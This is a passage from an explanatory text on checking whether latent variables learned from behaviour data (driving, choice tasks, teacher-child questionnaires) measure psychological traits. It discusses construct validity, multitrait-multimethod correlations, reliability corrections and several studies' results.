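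The slider test would need a measure of how similar two drives are, which is not easy to choose. In the study by Ross and colleagues, eight of the ten people who thought aloud complained that the agreement percentage didn't match their own sense of similarity, even though the task used only pictures of digits.

Judges also see only behaviour. If they all say a car looks aggressive, the researcher learns that people share an impression of it, but not what motivates the driver.

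### When no simulator has set the trait

For real drivers, the researcher can only compare z with other imperfect measures of the trait. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as anxiety, whose true level nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a test against predictions from a theory of the trait. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts how scores on a good anxiety test will relate to other tests, differ between groups and change over time. Researchers become more or less confident that the test measures anxiety depending on how well these predictions hold. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the trait.

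If z1 measures aggressiveness, for example, drivers with high values should report more tailgating on a questionnaire, and their passengers should describe them as pushy. The drivers' values should also still be high a month later.

Agreement with a single questionnaire isn't enough, because z1 might agree equally well with questionnaires about other traits. Campbell and Fiske addressed this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) by recommending that researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more strongly than measures of different traits do, even those that share a method.

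Suppose a researcher believes that z1 tracks aggressiveness and z2 tracks distractibility, and gives the drivers a questionnaire on each. The table shows two possible sets of correlations.

| Pair of measures | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| z1 and aggressiveness questionnaire | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| z2 and distractibility questionnaire | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| z1 and distractibility questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.40 |
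| z2 and aggressiveness questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| z1 and z2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The two questionnaires | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A researcher who reported only the first two rows would describe both cases the same way. But in case A, each latent agrees mainly with its own questionnaire. In case B, each latent agrees about equally with both questionnaires, and the two latents agree with each other far more than with anything else. The latents in case B may both be tracking something broader, such as how erratically a person drives, or something about the recordings.

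The second method has to be independent of the first. A count of hard braking from the same recording that produced z1 would be a poor choice, because heavy traffic that day would affect both. Questionnaires avoid this problem, but people may not notice or admit how closely they follow the car ahead.

A trait should also be stable. The researcher can record each driver on several days and on different kinds of road, and check whether the drivers stay in roughly the same order on z1. If the order holds from day to day but changes between the motorway and the city, z1 may describe how someone handles motorways. If the order holds only while people drive their own cars to work, z1 may describe the car or the commute.

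Finally, the drivers' order should stay the same when the model is retrained from new random starting weights. If the order matches only after the researcher rotates one latent space to align with the other, the evidence supports a latent direction, not z1 itself.

### How unreliable measures limit a correlation

A correlation between z1 and a questionnaire can be low even if they measure the same trait, because both contain random error. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between people. If errors on different occasions are independent, reliability equals the correlation between two repetitions of the measure.

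Independent errors don't change how z1 and the questionnaire vary together, but they widen the spread of both. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of z1 × reliability of the questionnaire).

If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and z1 has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of only √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59. An observed correlation of 0.40 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.68.

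This correction is easy to abuse because a lower reliability estimate produces a higher corrected correlation. If the researcher put the reliability of z1 at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same 0.40 would become 0.87. Researchers should always report the uncorrected figure too. Some weak results also remain weak after correction. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the best Big Five correlation that Cho and Cheong reported in *Personality Latents*, 0.208, would rise to only 0.35.

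Collecting more data is better than correcting afterwards. If one recording gives a reliability of 0.5, the average of k recordings has a reliability of 0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1)). Four recordings raise the reliability to 0.8 and the ceiling on the correlation from 0.59 to 0.75. The formula assumes that errors are independent across recordings. Four recordings of the same commute share a road, so some of the apparent gain in reliability would come from the road.

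### Two numbers for the way a person chooses

In *Disentangled behavioral representations*, Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues (2019) tested a latent first on simulated decision-makers and then on people. Each chose repeatedly between two options that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. An encoder takes someone's choices and rewards and outputs the latent, z, which consists of two numbers. The decoder turns z into the weights of a second network, which predicts the person's next choice. Every value of z therefore defines a complete simulated decision-maker.

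The loss includes an unusual term to keep the two axes apart. Let u be the difference between the second network's scores for the two options. The term penalises

∂²u / ∂z1∂z2,

which is the extent to which the effect of z1 on the choice depends on the value of z2.

The 1,500 simulated decision-makers differed in how strongly they responded to rewards and in how much they tended to repeat their last choice. With the extra penalty term, z1 mainly tracked repetition and z2 mainly tracked response to rewards, whereas each axis mixed the two traits without it. The term doesn't always prevent rotation, because if both traits affect u linearly, every rotation of them does too, and the penalty is zero for all of them.

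The model also had exactly as many latent axes as the simulation had traits, as one reviewer pointed out in the peer reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published for *Disentangled behavioural representations*. It wouldn't have this advantage with people, because nobody knows the right number of axes for human behaviour.

The human data came from 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy volunteers, who each completed 12 rounds with different payout probabilities. Dezfouli and colleagues made two predictions in advance, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. One was that rounds by the same person would lie closer together in the latent space than rounds by different people, and the data supported it (p < 0.001). This is evidence of stability, but only within one task. The test also included no new people, because eight rounds from each person were used for training and the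 other four to decide when to stop training.

They also expected the three groups to differ. On z2, the bipolar group differed clearly from the healthy group (p < 0.001), and the depressed group differed from it less clearly (p < 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly on z1. This doesn't show that z2 measures response to rewards in people, because the model learned a new latent space from the human data, and z2 in that space doesn't correspond to z2 in the simulation. Medication could also have affected the patients' choices.

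Another reviewer saw no comparison with any alternative method and asked whether a much simpler one, such as averaging the principal components of short stretches of choices, would have separated the groups equally well. The group difference is therefore decent evidence that patients chose differently, but it does little to show that this model was needed to find it.

A person's choices can also vary with mood or strategy. *Learning signatures of decision making from many individuals playing the same game* (2023) describes a model that represents behaviour at three timescales, trained on data from 1,000 people choosing between three options. It has separate latent spaces for the recent past, the short term and the long term. The long-term space is meant to hold the differences between individuals. A driving model could copy this design, using recordings from several weeks rather than a single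 sitting for the long-term space.

### 133 tests against questionnaires

*PsyWorld* (Qin, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared learned latents with psychological questionnaires. Its 313 participants filled in scales covering stress, anxiety, depression and motivation, then played a game in which they moved between virtual rooms, collected coins and sometimes teleported. The paper's model predicts what a player will do next. At each step it selects one of 128 codes, though it used only 19 of them. Each code is a learned vector that summarises how the situation is about to change.

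For each participant, Qin and colleagues counted how often the model used each code, and correlated these frequencies with seven of the scales. None of the 133 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest were between about 0.11 and 0.19 in size and were significant only before correction, when about seven of 133 tests would be significant by chance. Because the scales overlap, chance correlations also tend to occur together, which may be why one code was significantly correlated with four scales before correction.

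Qin and colleagues conclude that the codes summarise what happens next in the game and are not labels for traits, symptoms or diagnoses. They add that the result doesn't prove disentanglement. This reading is sensible, and more careful than naming the codes after their largest correlations.

The result doesn't rule out modest relationships. With about 297 people in a typical test, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.20 to be significant after correction. If the scales had a reliability of 0.7 and the code frequencies 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.18, and the study would usually miss it. A strong relationship between one code and one trait is much less likely, because a study of this size should have detected it.

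The model's inputs also included the questionnaire answers, so a code could have tracked anxiety scores simply because the model had received them. This would have made a significant correlation hard to interpret. The lack of one is more striking, because the model could have copied the scores into its codes, but doing so was apparently not useful.

The model nevertheless predicted the next action of people it hadn't seen with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model that predicted actions directly. The codes added little to this accuracy, since a version without them scored 90.1%, but they did improve the predicted mix of actions.

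If a latent predicts behaviour well but doesn't match any questionnaire, the questionnaire may be the weaker measure. Chen, Weng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* that questionnaires often reduce people to a few dimensions that have little to do with the task. In their economic decision task, models with learned representations of individuals predicted choices better than well-known models based on behavioural theory. This is a good reason to use such a latent for prediction, but it gives little reason to call the latent "risk aversion" or "aggressiveness", because those names refer to what other measures of those traits have in common.

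### One dataset, different structures

The training objective also affects which differences between people a latent captures. Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026), in *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, analysed questionnaires covering 757 teacher-child pairs, made up of preschool children in Cyprus and their teachers. The teachers answered 139 questions about their own wellbeing and work, and 82 about each child's behaviour.

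Cao and colleagues applied PCA to the children's items and obtained four groups, ranging from well adjusted to high risk. The groups differed enormously on the three behaviour scales, but this was nearly inevitable because they were formed from the same items.

A second model learned to place each teacher close to the children they taught. In 56.1% of teacher-child pairs, the child was among the ten closest to the teacher, compared with 2.0% for PCA. But when Cao and colleagues grouped the children by their position in this latent space, the groups did not differ significantly on two of the three behaviour scales.

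A third model had to match teachers with children and predict the children's behaviour at the same time. Its groups were much more compact, and two of the behaviour scales now differed significantly between them, but the matching score fell to 4.4%. Cao and colleagues describe the result as a partial recovery of the behavioural structure. The recovery was very limited, because a probe on the new latents still predicted one behaviour scale slightly worse than guessing the average (R² = −0.009).

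Because the teachers also rated the children, the second model could have matched teacher and child by how the teacher fills in forms, such as favouring the ends of the scale, rather than by a bond between them. Campbell and Fiske described this shared-method problem. The same 757 pairs also seem to have been used for both training and testing, so the model may have memorised some of them.

The model ranked the right child first in 55 of 757 pairs (7.3%), but the highest possible score was also low. If a teacher's own answers are the same in every pair, the model ranks the same child first each time and can be right for only one of that teacher's children. With 96 teachers, the highest possible score is then 96 out of 757, or 12.7%. Since it got 55 right, the model ranked one of the teacher's own pupils first for more than half of the teachers. This fits a model that can identify a child's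 class but captures little about the individual child.

Driving models could diverge in the same way. An encoder that learns to reconstruct trajectories has to represent speed and following distance, while one that learns to recognise which recordings come from the same driver may do better by representing how the car's brakes respond or the driver's route to work. Even if both were trained on the same recordings and called models of driving style, a questionnaire study that validated one would not validate the other.
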